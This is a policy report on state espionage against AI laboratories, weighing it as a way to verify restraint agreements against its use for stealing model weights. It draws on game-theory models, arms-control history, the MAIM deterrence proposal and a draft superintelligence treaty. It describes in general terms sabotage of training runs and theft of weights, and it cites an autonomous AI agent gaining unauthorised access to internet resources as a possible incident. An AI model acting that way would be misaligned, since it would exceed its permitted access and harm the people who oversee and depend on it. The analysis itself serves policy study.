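# Espionage on AI Developers as Monitoring and as Theft

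## What a spy can learn from an AI developer, and what a spy can take

Espionage on AI developers is the secret collection of information, without consent, from the companies and laboratories that build advanced AI systems. States do it mainly by breaking into computer networks and recruiting insiders. Their aim can be to monitor a rival or to steal from it. If a rival has promised to limit some part of its AI development, a spy may be able to find out whether it is keeping the promise. But a spy with enough access to find that out may also be able to steal the AI system itself or the research behind it.

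No promise of this kind currently binds the United States and China. Claims about spying as a check on such a promise are therefore based on theory and the history of nuclear arms control, whereas concern about theft already shapes policy.

### Training runs and their products

A developer makes a large AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months. The chips gradually adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP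 to train.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (word fragment) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The finished weights, at two bytes each, take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive.

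A developer also owns algorithmic insights, the techniques and design ideas that produce a better system from the same chips and data. Some of these take up a large body of code, while an engineer could explain others in a short conversation.

### Promises of restraint, and how to check them

A restraint agreement is a formal or tacit deal in which states limit some AI development. The obvious candidate is a cap on the FLOP used in any one training run. Wasil and colleagues also consider licences for training runs and limits on the size of data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives a different kind of example, in which a developer stops training once a model's skill at cyberattack reaches a set level on an objective benchmark.

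A state defects from such an agreement when it breaks or exploits it for its own advantage. It might race in secret, or it might keep to the cap and steal from the other side, which has slowed down. The fear of defection can prevent an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. This fear creates interest in verification, which means judging from the available evidence whether a party complies. Wasil and colleagues want the evidence to be reliable and early enough to warn of a violation before the violator has built up a meaningful lead.

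What would a spy have to find out? Baker and colleagues divide up the job of verification in a way that helps here. For the computing that a state admits to, someone must check that it trained its models in the way it claims, and that the models have the properties it claims for them, such as a low score on a test of dangerous skills. For everything else, someone must check that the known data centres have no unexplained use, and that there are no hidden ones. The same authors describe six ways of doing this. Five of them are devices or agreed procedures: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff. The sixth is national intelligence, including human, cyber and signals intelligence. It has precedents, and a state may be able to do it alone. Against that, they call it more adversarial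 than the rest, harder for third parties to verify, and of unclear effectiveness. (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, would need intelligence of this kind to work at all.)

Espionage is a form of what game theorists call private monitoring, in which each side sees only its own evidence and cannot be sure what the other has seen. Suppose American intelligence reads a Chinese laboratory's records and finds nothing wrong. Washington can relax, but Beijing does not know that Washington has looked, let alone what it concluded, and Washington cannot publish the evidence without revealing how it got in. If both governments had read the same inspector's report, each would know what the other knew.

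### Four channels into a rival's programme

Intrusion and recruitment are espionage in the strict sense. Watching from outside and questioning a public model are milder, but they are worth comparing with the other two because the balance between what a spy can learn and what a spy can take is so different.

| Channel | Compliance evidence it yields | What it lets the spy take |
|---|---|---|
| Observation from outside (satellites, power, customs and financial data) | Existence and size of data centres; a rough ceiling on their computation | Almost nothing, beyond a list of sites |
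| Cyber intrusion | Records of training runs, computation used, test results, internal plans | Weights, code, training data, written-up algorithmic insights |
| Recruited insiders | Hidden projects, false declarations, managers' intentions | Algorithmic insights carried in memory; any files the insider can reach |
| Querying a public model | What the released model can do | Answers that can serve as training data for another model |

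Wasil and colleagues describe ways to monitor AI development from outside. Commercial satellites resolve objects smaller than a metre and can show cooling units and equipment being moved. Infrared imaging detects the heat of working chips, which is hard to mask. Customs officials may notice a surge of high-end chips into a region with no declared use for them, and banks can flag large purchases of hardware.

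Electricity is probably the most informative of these signs, since an analyst can turn energy into an approximate count of operations. If a site draws 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site has about 71,000 chips and can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. At that rate, it could pass 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the 2024 figure, in about forty days. But the site might draw much the same power answering customers' questions, so a power reading gives an upper limit on training without showing that any took place. If the assumption about the chips is off by a factor of two, so is that limit.

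Wasil and colleagues think that coarse measurements of this kind may catch only large violations, and they list ways around each method. A state can put a data centre underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. It can also build the data centre inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, make its own chips or use old ones, or spread the work over many small sites. A rival cannot copy a model from a satellite photograph. At most it learns where things are, which would matter chiefly to a saboteur. Monitoring may still involve some theft, because a government may have to obtain another country's grid data by espionage.

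An intruder on a developer's network can learn far more than an analyst with satellite images. Training configurations, logs of chip use, test results and internal messages can help show whether there was a training run, how large it was, and whether the model really passed the tests its developer reported. The number of weights and the number of training tokens would be almost enough to check compliance with a plain FLOP cap. But the developer's systems also hold the weights, code and data, and an intruder who can read the records may well be able to reach those too. According to Baker and colleagues, much of verification consists of identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that someone can run tests on them. They also list models, data and code as the information that verification must protect from theft. How far this overlap can be avoided depends on the rule, and a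 rule about dangerous capabilities plausibly requires much closer access than a cap on computation.

Recruited insiders can report what nobody writes down, such as the existence of a second, undeclared project or management's plan to break the cap next year. The literature on verification treats such people mainly as whistleblowers, who report violations to a verifying body. Baker and colleagues favour a version in which these reports are narrow and private. A recruited agent may have the same knowledge, but a foreign intelligence service chooses the questions and need not limit them to compliance. Algorithmic insights are especially exposed because an engineer can carry them out in memory, where no search will find them. A state with something to hide will keep the team small and maintain tight secrecy. Baker and colleagues think the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number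 and loyalty of accomplices, and the same is presumably true of recruited agents.

The remaining channel is a rival's public model, which a state can question through an ordinary account to learn what the model can do. The answers are direct evidence if the agreement limits capabilities and rather weak evidence if it limits computation. In both cases they show only a minimum, since the rival may have a better model that it has not released. Governments already contemplate doing this openly. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Department of Commerce, study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations as appropriate, although the subject is Communist Party talking points and censorship rather than compliance with an agreement. Questioning a model does not ordinarily reveal its weights, but it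 can still transfer something of value through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a thief has nothing more to take from that model.

### A photographed missile and a copied model

Cold War governments had much less of this difficulty when they used spying for verification. Under some of their arms limitation treaties, as Baker recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union relied only on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's ready-to-use nuclear weapons. Washington could learn from a photograph that a missile was there without acquiring the missile.

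A spy who gains access to a model can copy it. The owner keeps the original and may not notice, while the thief has the product of a training run that took thousands of chips and perhaps several months. Monitoring an AI developer can therefore change the balance that the agreement was supposed to keep steady, whereas monitoring missiles was fairly safe for both sides.

The contrast between nuclear and AI espionage can be exaggerated. Information about missiles was dangerous too, because an attacker has to know where missiles are to destroy them, though the American and Soviet governments eventually agreed to share even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Spies also stole nuclear technology. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, and they tested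 their first bomb only in 1949. A stolen algorithmic insight is similar to that design, because the recipient still has to do the training run. Stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb, because they need only chips to run on. But they become outdated as the developer trains better models, and a thief who took the weights without the methods may struggle to keep up.

### How things stand in late 2026

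American agencies already have a general brief to watch foreign AI developers. The U.S. government's plan of July 2025 recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy work together to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence" on advanced AI projects abroad that could bear on national security. This recommendation, one of several on AI adoption, specifies no country, no method of collection and no agreement to check compliance with, and its wording would cover nearly anything a leading laboratory does. The item just before it concerns regular assessments of how far the security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools. The brief therefore covers what rivals can do, but not whether they keep their agreements.

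As well as seeking insight into foreign laboratories, the government proposes in the same plan to keep foreigners out of American ones. It would work with American developers to protect their innovations from malicious cyber actors and insider threats, and write standards for high-security military and intelligence data centres that can resist the most capable states.

So far, Washington and Beijing have done little more than talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, next in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese State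 Council confirmed almost the same text a day later, calling the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought it possible that the two powers would set up a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. Triolo added that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. This is a small case of the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that reassures a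 rival can also expose one's secrets. A government that explains an incident will usually have to reveal something about the system that caused it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the meeting, Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and have each side alert the other to serious incidents. Afterwards he announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks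 includes the agreement. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese account of the meeting, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, includes a pledge to cooperate more on AI. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

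None of these commitments limits training runs or gives anyone the right to enter a data centre. The understanding on military decisions comes closest to a promise of restraint, but it covers the use of AI rather than its development, and it would be unusually hard to check. Satellite images and questions put to a public model would not show whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved one made by a machine. To find out, a government with no agreed right to inspect would have to break into a network or recruit an informant.

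## Why the same intrusion can support an agreement and weaken it

Hackers inside a rival's laboratories make it riskier for the rival to cheat on a cap. If the hackers also copy models, they make complying less attractive, because the rival then has its work stolen while it holds back. Scholars of arms control have studied a similar problem, in which inspectors who count a state's weapons may also learn how to destroy them.

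### The transparency–security trade-off

Two rivals who can foresee the outcome of an arms race should be able to negotiate the same outcome and save the money, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states resist inspection because inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, explains too little, because a state that intends to comply could otherwise let the other side look.

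In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. In every period the watcher either makes an offer over whatever the two dispute or takes a costly action, such as a war or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. If an investment does not produce weapons straight away, the watcher has some chance of detecting the attempt. Admitting monitors raises that chance, but it may also improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict and worsen the other state's.

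An agreement needs enough monitoring to make detection likely enough that the inspected state would rather comply than arm in secret. But the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information, by attacking or arming, than comply itself. Any level of monitoring that meets both conditions supports an agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no level does, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

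Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however much a state stood to gain by cheating. This is because a state with nothing to lose from openness can open up until any cheating is certain to be detected. The state watching it is then no worse off than it would have been without a deal, and both save the cost of the race. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

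The room between floor and ceiling depends on what monitors have to see and what is near it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on making it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Weapons work is quick and easy to disguise, and it could take place on any of many military bases full of unrelated secrets, so inspectors would need much more access to be equally confident. Training runs probably resemble weapons work more than enrichment. The buildings that house them are large, but the evidence monitors need is inside and may be close to the weights.

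Iraq is their most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of the inspections. Their conclusion about the war is harder to support, since a government that wanted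 Saddam gone might have found other grounds.

Between the world wars, spies helped to make an agreement possible. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships and provided for no inspections because none were needed. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about one. The spies needed to see a hull on a slipway, which was of little use to a thief. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, whose strength was hard to judge from outside because it depended on conscripts and civilian factories. Inspectors could have assessed it, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

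The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this system, but they accepted it anyway.

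### Why a state's own spying might be exempt

Coe and Vaynman count recruited spies, eavesdropping and overhead photographs as unilateral monitoring, which needs no consent from the target. An agreement that relies on it only needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, because the monitoring adds no new danger for the target. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, gives the example of satellites that already photograph a rival's bases. Using those photographs to check a treaty leaves the rival no more exposed than before.

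By this reasoning, espionage on AI developers would be exempt too, since intelligence services break into laboratories with or without a treaty. But the reasoning holds only if an agreement doesn't change the spying. Vaynman mentions a case in which one may have. When satellites were scarce, a treaty eased the burden on American intelligence because the other side volunteered information and promised not to hide its weapons. That may have left more capacity for other spying, and so exposed the rival a little more.

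Vaynman lists unilateral monitoring as one of three factors that decide whether a new technology will make arms control easier. Another is demonstrable control, the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove the limit to the state under inspection. A mounted camera, for example, can have a fixed line of sight and resolution. A human inspector can keep to an agreed route, but nobody can fully control where he looks or check what he remembers. A drawback of proving the limit is that the monitoring state may have to explain how its equipment works. A hacker has even less demonstrable control. He may have strict orders to read only the training logs, but he cannot prove this to a target that is not supposed to know he is there. Much of the case for agreed inspection rests on this difference between inspectors and hackers.

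Vaynman's remaining factor is concealment, which makes closer monitoring necessary when it hides violations and tolerable when it hides unrelated secrets. She expects most inventions to do some of both. A state may also attack its rival's intelligence directly. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023), in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, model a state that threatens to retaliate if its intelligence indicates that a rival has made a secret move, such as building a bomb. This intelligence is already unreliable, and the rival may be able to turn it into pure noise, though the first state cannot tell whether the rival has this ability. The rival does better with the ability, which suggests that a state planning to break a cap would invest in deceiving spies.

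In 2021, Vaynman judged that states' use of AI for monitoring would make arms control agreements less likely. AI would speed up intelligence analysis, but it could fail unexpectedly and help with spoofing, and states could not easily show each other what their algorithms had extracted from the data. She expected small satellites to make agreements more likely. She was writing about using AI to verify limits on weapons, so her conclusion applies only indirectly to agreements that limit AI.

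### A repeated game of restraint

The following game illustrates how much theft an agreement can withstand. It is original to this report, and its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Two states decide in every period whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one races in secret while the other holds back, the one that races gets 5 and the other gets 0. A payoff in the next period is worth d = 0.8 of the same payoff now. If a state cheats, the other's spies catch it with probability q, and from then on both race forever. If the spies miss it, the victim notices nothing and the deal continues.

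While the deal lasts, spying also lowers each state's payoff by c per period. This is a net loss, because a state that loses secrets to its rival may be stealing some too. If the thefts cancelled out, c would be zero. It is positive if the two states together lose more than they gain, for instance because both spend heavily on security or because the stolen work leaks to others.

A state that keeps the deal gets 3 − c in every period, which is worth V = (3 − c)/(1 − d) in total. If it cheats once, it gets 5 − c immediately. With probability q the spies catch it, and its future is then worth 1/(1 − d). With probability 1 − q they do not, and its future is still worth V. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if

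V ≥ 5 − c + d[q/(1 − d) + (1 − q)V].

The cheat gains 2 now. From the next period on, it risks the difference between a future under the deal and a future of racing, which is (2 − c)/(1 − d). The condition simplifies to

q ≥ 2(1 − d)/(d(2 − c)),

or q ≥ 0.5/(2 − c) when d is 0.8. If spying costs nothing, the spies need to catch a cheat only a quarter of the time. If it costs each side 1 per period, they need to catch it half the time, and at 1.5 they need to catch it every time. If c is higher than that, even perfect spies cannot hold the deal together, although restraint still pays both states more than racing until c reaches 2. More patient states can put up with more theft. With d at 0.9 and c at 1, for example, q need only be about 0.22.

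This treats theft and detection as separate, but an intruder who goes deeper into a network will often get better at both. Let x be the depth of spying, from 0 to 1, and suppose that q = x and c = kx, where k measures how much theft comes with each unit of detection. If d is again 0.8, restraint requires x(2 − kx) ≥ 0.5.

| Theft per unit of detection (k) | Depths of spying (x) that support restraint |
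|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 and above |
| 1 | About 0.29 and above |
| 1.5 | About 0.33 and above |
| 1.8 | Between about 0.38 and 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 only |
| More than 2 | None |

At k = 1.8, spies who go to a depth of 0.3 catch too few cheats. At 0.8 they catch enough, but steal so much that the deal is no longer worth protecting. The expression x(2 − kx) has a maximum of 1/k, at x = 1/k, so it never reaches 0.5 when k is above 2.

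The workable depth of spying has a lower and an upper limit, like the level of openness in Coe and Vaynman's model, but the upper limit has a different cause. In their model, too much openness gives the monitoring state a reason to attack or arm. In this game, deep spying makes the deal less valuable to the states that suffer the theft, so they become more willing to cheat and risk losing the deal.

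### When the theft would happen anyway

So far, we have assumed that theft stops when the agreement ends. This is implausible, because racing states have strong reasons to steal. Suppose instead that theft continues at the same rate. The payoff from racing is then 1 − c instead of 1, the difference between the two futures is 2/(1 − d) regardless of c, and a q of 0.25 is enough to sustain the agreement. Theft leaves both states worse off, but it gives neither an extra reason to cheat. Vaynman's exception holds in this situation.

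Theft therefore weakens an agreement only if it does more damage during the agreement than after it ends. If spying lowers each side's payoff by c during the deal and by c′ afterward, the condition becomes q ≥ 0.5/(2 − c + c′). An agreement could increase the losses from theft in several ways. A state under a cap may steal more because it can no longer catch up by training larger models. Governments may tolerate intrusions they would otherwise have blocked because they serve as a form of verification. Stolen weights might also stay useful for longer if their owner is slower to train a successor.

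An agreement could also reduce theft, perhaps because a state less afraid of falling behind has less reason to take risks. If c were 0.5 under the deal and 1 without it, a q of 0.2 would be enough, less than the deal would need if nobody stole anything. The United States and China have no binding cap in force, so nobody has been able to observe whether an agreement increases or reduces theft. The exception therefore depends on how governments would behave under an agreement, not only on the fact that espionage needs no consent.

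### A leader and a laggard

One state may have much more worth stealing than the other. Suppose theft moves 1 unit per period from the leader to the laggard while the deal lasts, destroys nothing, and stops when the deal ends. Under the deal, the leader gets 2 and the laggard gets 4. The loss from theft, c, is 1 for the leader and −1 for the laggard. The leader will therefore keep the deal only if the laggard's spies have at least a 0.5 chance of catching it cheating, while a chance of about 0.17 is enough for the laggard to keep it.

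The theft leaves the two states' combined payoff at 6, but if each side's spies catch 40 per cent of violations, the laggard complies and the leader cheats. To deter the leader, the laggard's spies have to catch more violations. If they do this by penetrating deeper, they may also steal more, which raises the detection rate they need. In principle the laggard could compensate the leader with some other concession, but to negotiate one it would have to put a value on thefts that it presumably denies.

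### What other models add

The game leaves out false alarms and the chance that a target will interpret an intrusion as the start of an attack. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies. The game also makes detection public, so both sides know at once that the deal is over, whereas a real spy's findings are private.

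*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) provides some experimental evidence on how much the privacy matters. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure of temptation as the game above. Some players learned exactly what their partner had done, some received an unreliable signal that both could see, and others received an unreliable signal that only they could see. Players sustained cooperation in all three treatments, although their strategies differed substantially. This is mildly encouraging, but the signals carried only information about past moves, and no player could use them to take something from the other.

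Game theorists have also modelled spies who learn an opponent's plans. *Information leakage forces cooperation* (Matsui, 1989) has the most hopeful result. Two players meet repeatedly, and there is a small chance that one of them discovers exactly what the other will do and can revise its own strategy at a slight loss. However small that chance, they reach an outcome in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Intuitively, a player stuck in a pointless race can adopt a plan that offers restraint to anyone who shows that they have read it. The player loses nothing if nobody reads the plan, and both can escape the race if a spy does. When both players can spy, the result holds only if the chance of discovery is small enough.

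In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), a spy pays for information that may be wrong. In one example, a chain store wants to scare off a new competitor by threatening a price war. The competitor does not believe the threat, because a price war would hurt the chain too. But if the competitor can spy on the chain's plans, the chain has a reason to commit itself to fighting, since the competitor may find out and stay away. In their 1998 working paper of the same name, Solan and Yariv find that when spying is cheap enough, some chains fight and others give way. A target can therefore gain from being spied on. Similarly, a state that really would answer a violation might want its rival to read its plans.

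Solan and Yariv also find that, in games with two choices for each player, the spy acts on the information as if it were certain. This is rational, because a report that would not change the spy's decision would not be worth buying. But it is more worrying when the decision is whether to abandon an agreement, because the report could be wrong.

A target's plans may stop being informative if it suspects that someone is reading them. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models a wartime target that communicates honestly when it knows nobody is listening and hedges when it thinks a spy might be. A laboratory that expected hackers could similarly keep misleading logs. In the game above, the same depth of spying would then yield less detection but might allow just as much theft.

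*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is about AI itself, and its result is the least favourable to spying. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The more the teams know about one another's capabilities and their own, the greater the danger of a disaster. Roughly speaking, a team that knows how close its competitors are also knows how much safety it must give up to win. The teams have no agreement to keep, so what they learn cannot deter a violation. Where there is an agreement, an intruder in a rival's laboratory would probably learn both whether the rival was keeping to a cap and how good its models were. A government that learned its rival was complying but was further ahead than anyone had thought might leave the agreement anyway.

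## The view that espionage should be accepted as verification

A government that cannot see what its rival is building may fear the worst and attack on a guess. Some strategists therefore conclude that AI developers should stay at least partly open to foreign spies. The best-known version of this view is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and named it after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

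### From visibility to deterrence

The argument starts from superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it and kept control of it might be able to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines, shoot down their missiles and dictate terms to them. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress in a year.

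Rivals would have reason to stop such a project whether they expected it to succeed or to go wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could. Above-ground data centres cannot survive hypersonic missiles, and underground ones take several times as long to build. Hackers can quietly spoil a training run, and because training is unpredictable anyway, the developer may put the result down to bad luck. Espionage comes first, since a saboteur has to know what to hit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to be easy. To spy on most AI companies, they write, a state needs only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. They sketch how a state's responses might escalate:

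| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's workplace messages, staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

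They group the theft of weights with sabotage and consider both more hostile than spying. But even the bottom level allows some theft, because engineers discuss algorithmic insights in workplace messages.

If each side knows that the other can see and sabotage its work, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance, and both can reach this conclusion without a treaty. Good intelligence also protects a state that is not making such a bid. A government with poor sources might attack a vast new data centre that is only used to answer customers' questions. A spy inside could report how the site is being used. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage among the things that would make MAIM more stable.

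In the previous section's repeated game, once one state catches the other cheating, both race and each gets 1 per period. Suppose they sabotage each other's projects instead, and each gets 0. The gain from keeping the deal then rises from 2 − c to 3 − c per period, so with d at 0.8 the spies need to catch a cheat with probability q ≥ 0.5/(3 − c). If theft lowers each side's payoff by 1 per period, that probability is 0.25, half of what the threat of a race requires. A harsher punishment therefore lets a deal survive worse spies or more theft. It also makes false alarms more harmful, and a rival may doubt that a government would carry out a threat that could start a war.

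Hendrycks and colleagues do not want governments to depend on spying alone. They argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that its rival has a reason to agree if it wants to keep its data centres running. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for hidden missile deployments. In time, an AI system at the inspected site might read the code and commands and report only whether the site was complying, which they call speculative but increasingly plausible. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments will not rush to build such tools without a strong reason, which they expect deterrence to provide. They hope MAIM can hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

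### Closed to criminals, open to rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep model weights away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Together, the two aims imply that a laboratory's security should be strong enough to keep out rogue actors but weak enough for a great power's intelligence service to get in.

They come closest to recommending such weakness when they discuss data centres. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres against attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states not to harden AI development against sabotage in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

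In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the same logic to computer security. He separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that it should, and breaks the prediction into three claims. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) to leave it almost powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If that happened too, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 25 per cent.

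Delaney thinks that whether this outcome is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how much better or worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one shared with China. He leaves the choice to his readers and gives advice for each answer. He suggests that those who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale, which would keep out even the most capable states. Without SL5, rivals could see more of each other's projects and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would have less need of missiles. He suggests that those who prefer the race should pursue SL5 and harden data centres in advance.

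Laboratories probably could not keep their security between these limits for long. Anyone who finds a software flaw can exploit it, even if the developer left it for Chinese intelligence. Pariah states can also have very good hackers, as North Korea does despite being poor and isolated. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the spread of capable AI hackers would lower the barriers for rogue actors. If it did, the gap between what criminals and great powers can break into would shrink, and a security level that was right one year could be too weak the next.

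### Theft in place of sabotage

Theft by spies can also keep the peace. Delaney notes that a laggard able to steal unsecured weights, even well into an intelligence recursion, may never fall far behind. It would then have no need to sabotage the leader, because the leader would never gain the decisive advantage that sabotage is meant to prevent.

Delaney offers this as a reason to doubt that China would attack, but he notes that China has fewer chips and so might not keep up even with the same models. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a recursion that begins with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. A thief with a fifth of the chips could run 2,000. Stolen weights would also go out of date faster during a recursion. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month-old copy would be as far behind as a copy two and a half years old is today. The thief would have to steal repeatedly from a developer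 with strong reason to tighten its security. Theft therefore reassures a laggard least during a recursion, which is when Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an attack.

If theft did work as a substitute for sabotage, it would also defeat much of the purpose of MAIM. Nobody would attack the leader, and the only reason its rivals would give it to slow down is that they would also get whatever it built.

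### A draft treaty that keeps the spies

Supporters of a formal treaty also want to keep espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research. David Abecassis is also a critic of MAIM. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² FLOP and restrict research into better methods. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

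Under Article X, the United States and China would each run an independent effort to verify compliance, built on the existing capabilities of its intelligence services. A new international body would pass everything it received to both, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues think each government would insist on its own analysis because neither trusts the other. They decided against making the body collect all the intelligence it needs, because this would be unprecedented, and they expect states to spy on suspected superintelligence projects anyway.

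The draft's rules for surprise inspections make spies more important still. The council that approves these inspections decides by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A government that suspected the other would have to rely on its own intelligence, or use that intelligence to persuade the other that refusing an inspection would look worse than agreeing to one.

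Article X also protects the spying itself, up to a point. Each state may use "national technical means", a Cold War term for satellites and other remote collection, and promises not to interfere with the other's means or hide things from them. Scher and colleagues borrowed this wording from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1972, a state could keep the promise by leaving the other's satellites alone and its own missile silos uncovered. But Scher and colleagues also count cyber capabilities as national technical means, which makes the promise much harder to interpret. They give no rule for whether a government has interfered with verification when a domestic developer repairs a flaw that a foreign intelligence service has been using. They also recommend better security for AI projects, to keep out terrorists and rogue states, so their plan needs much the same balance as MAIM.

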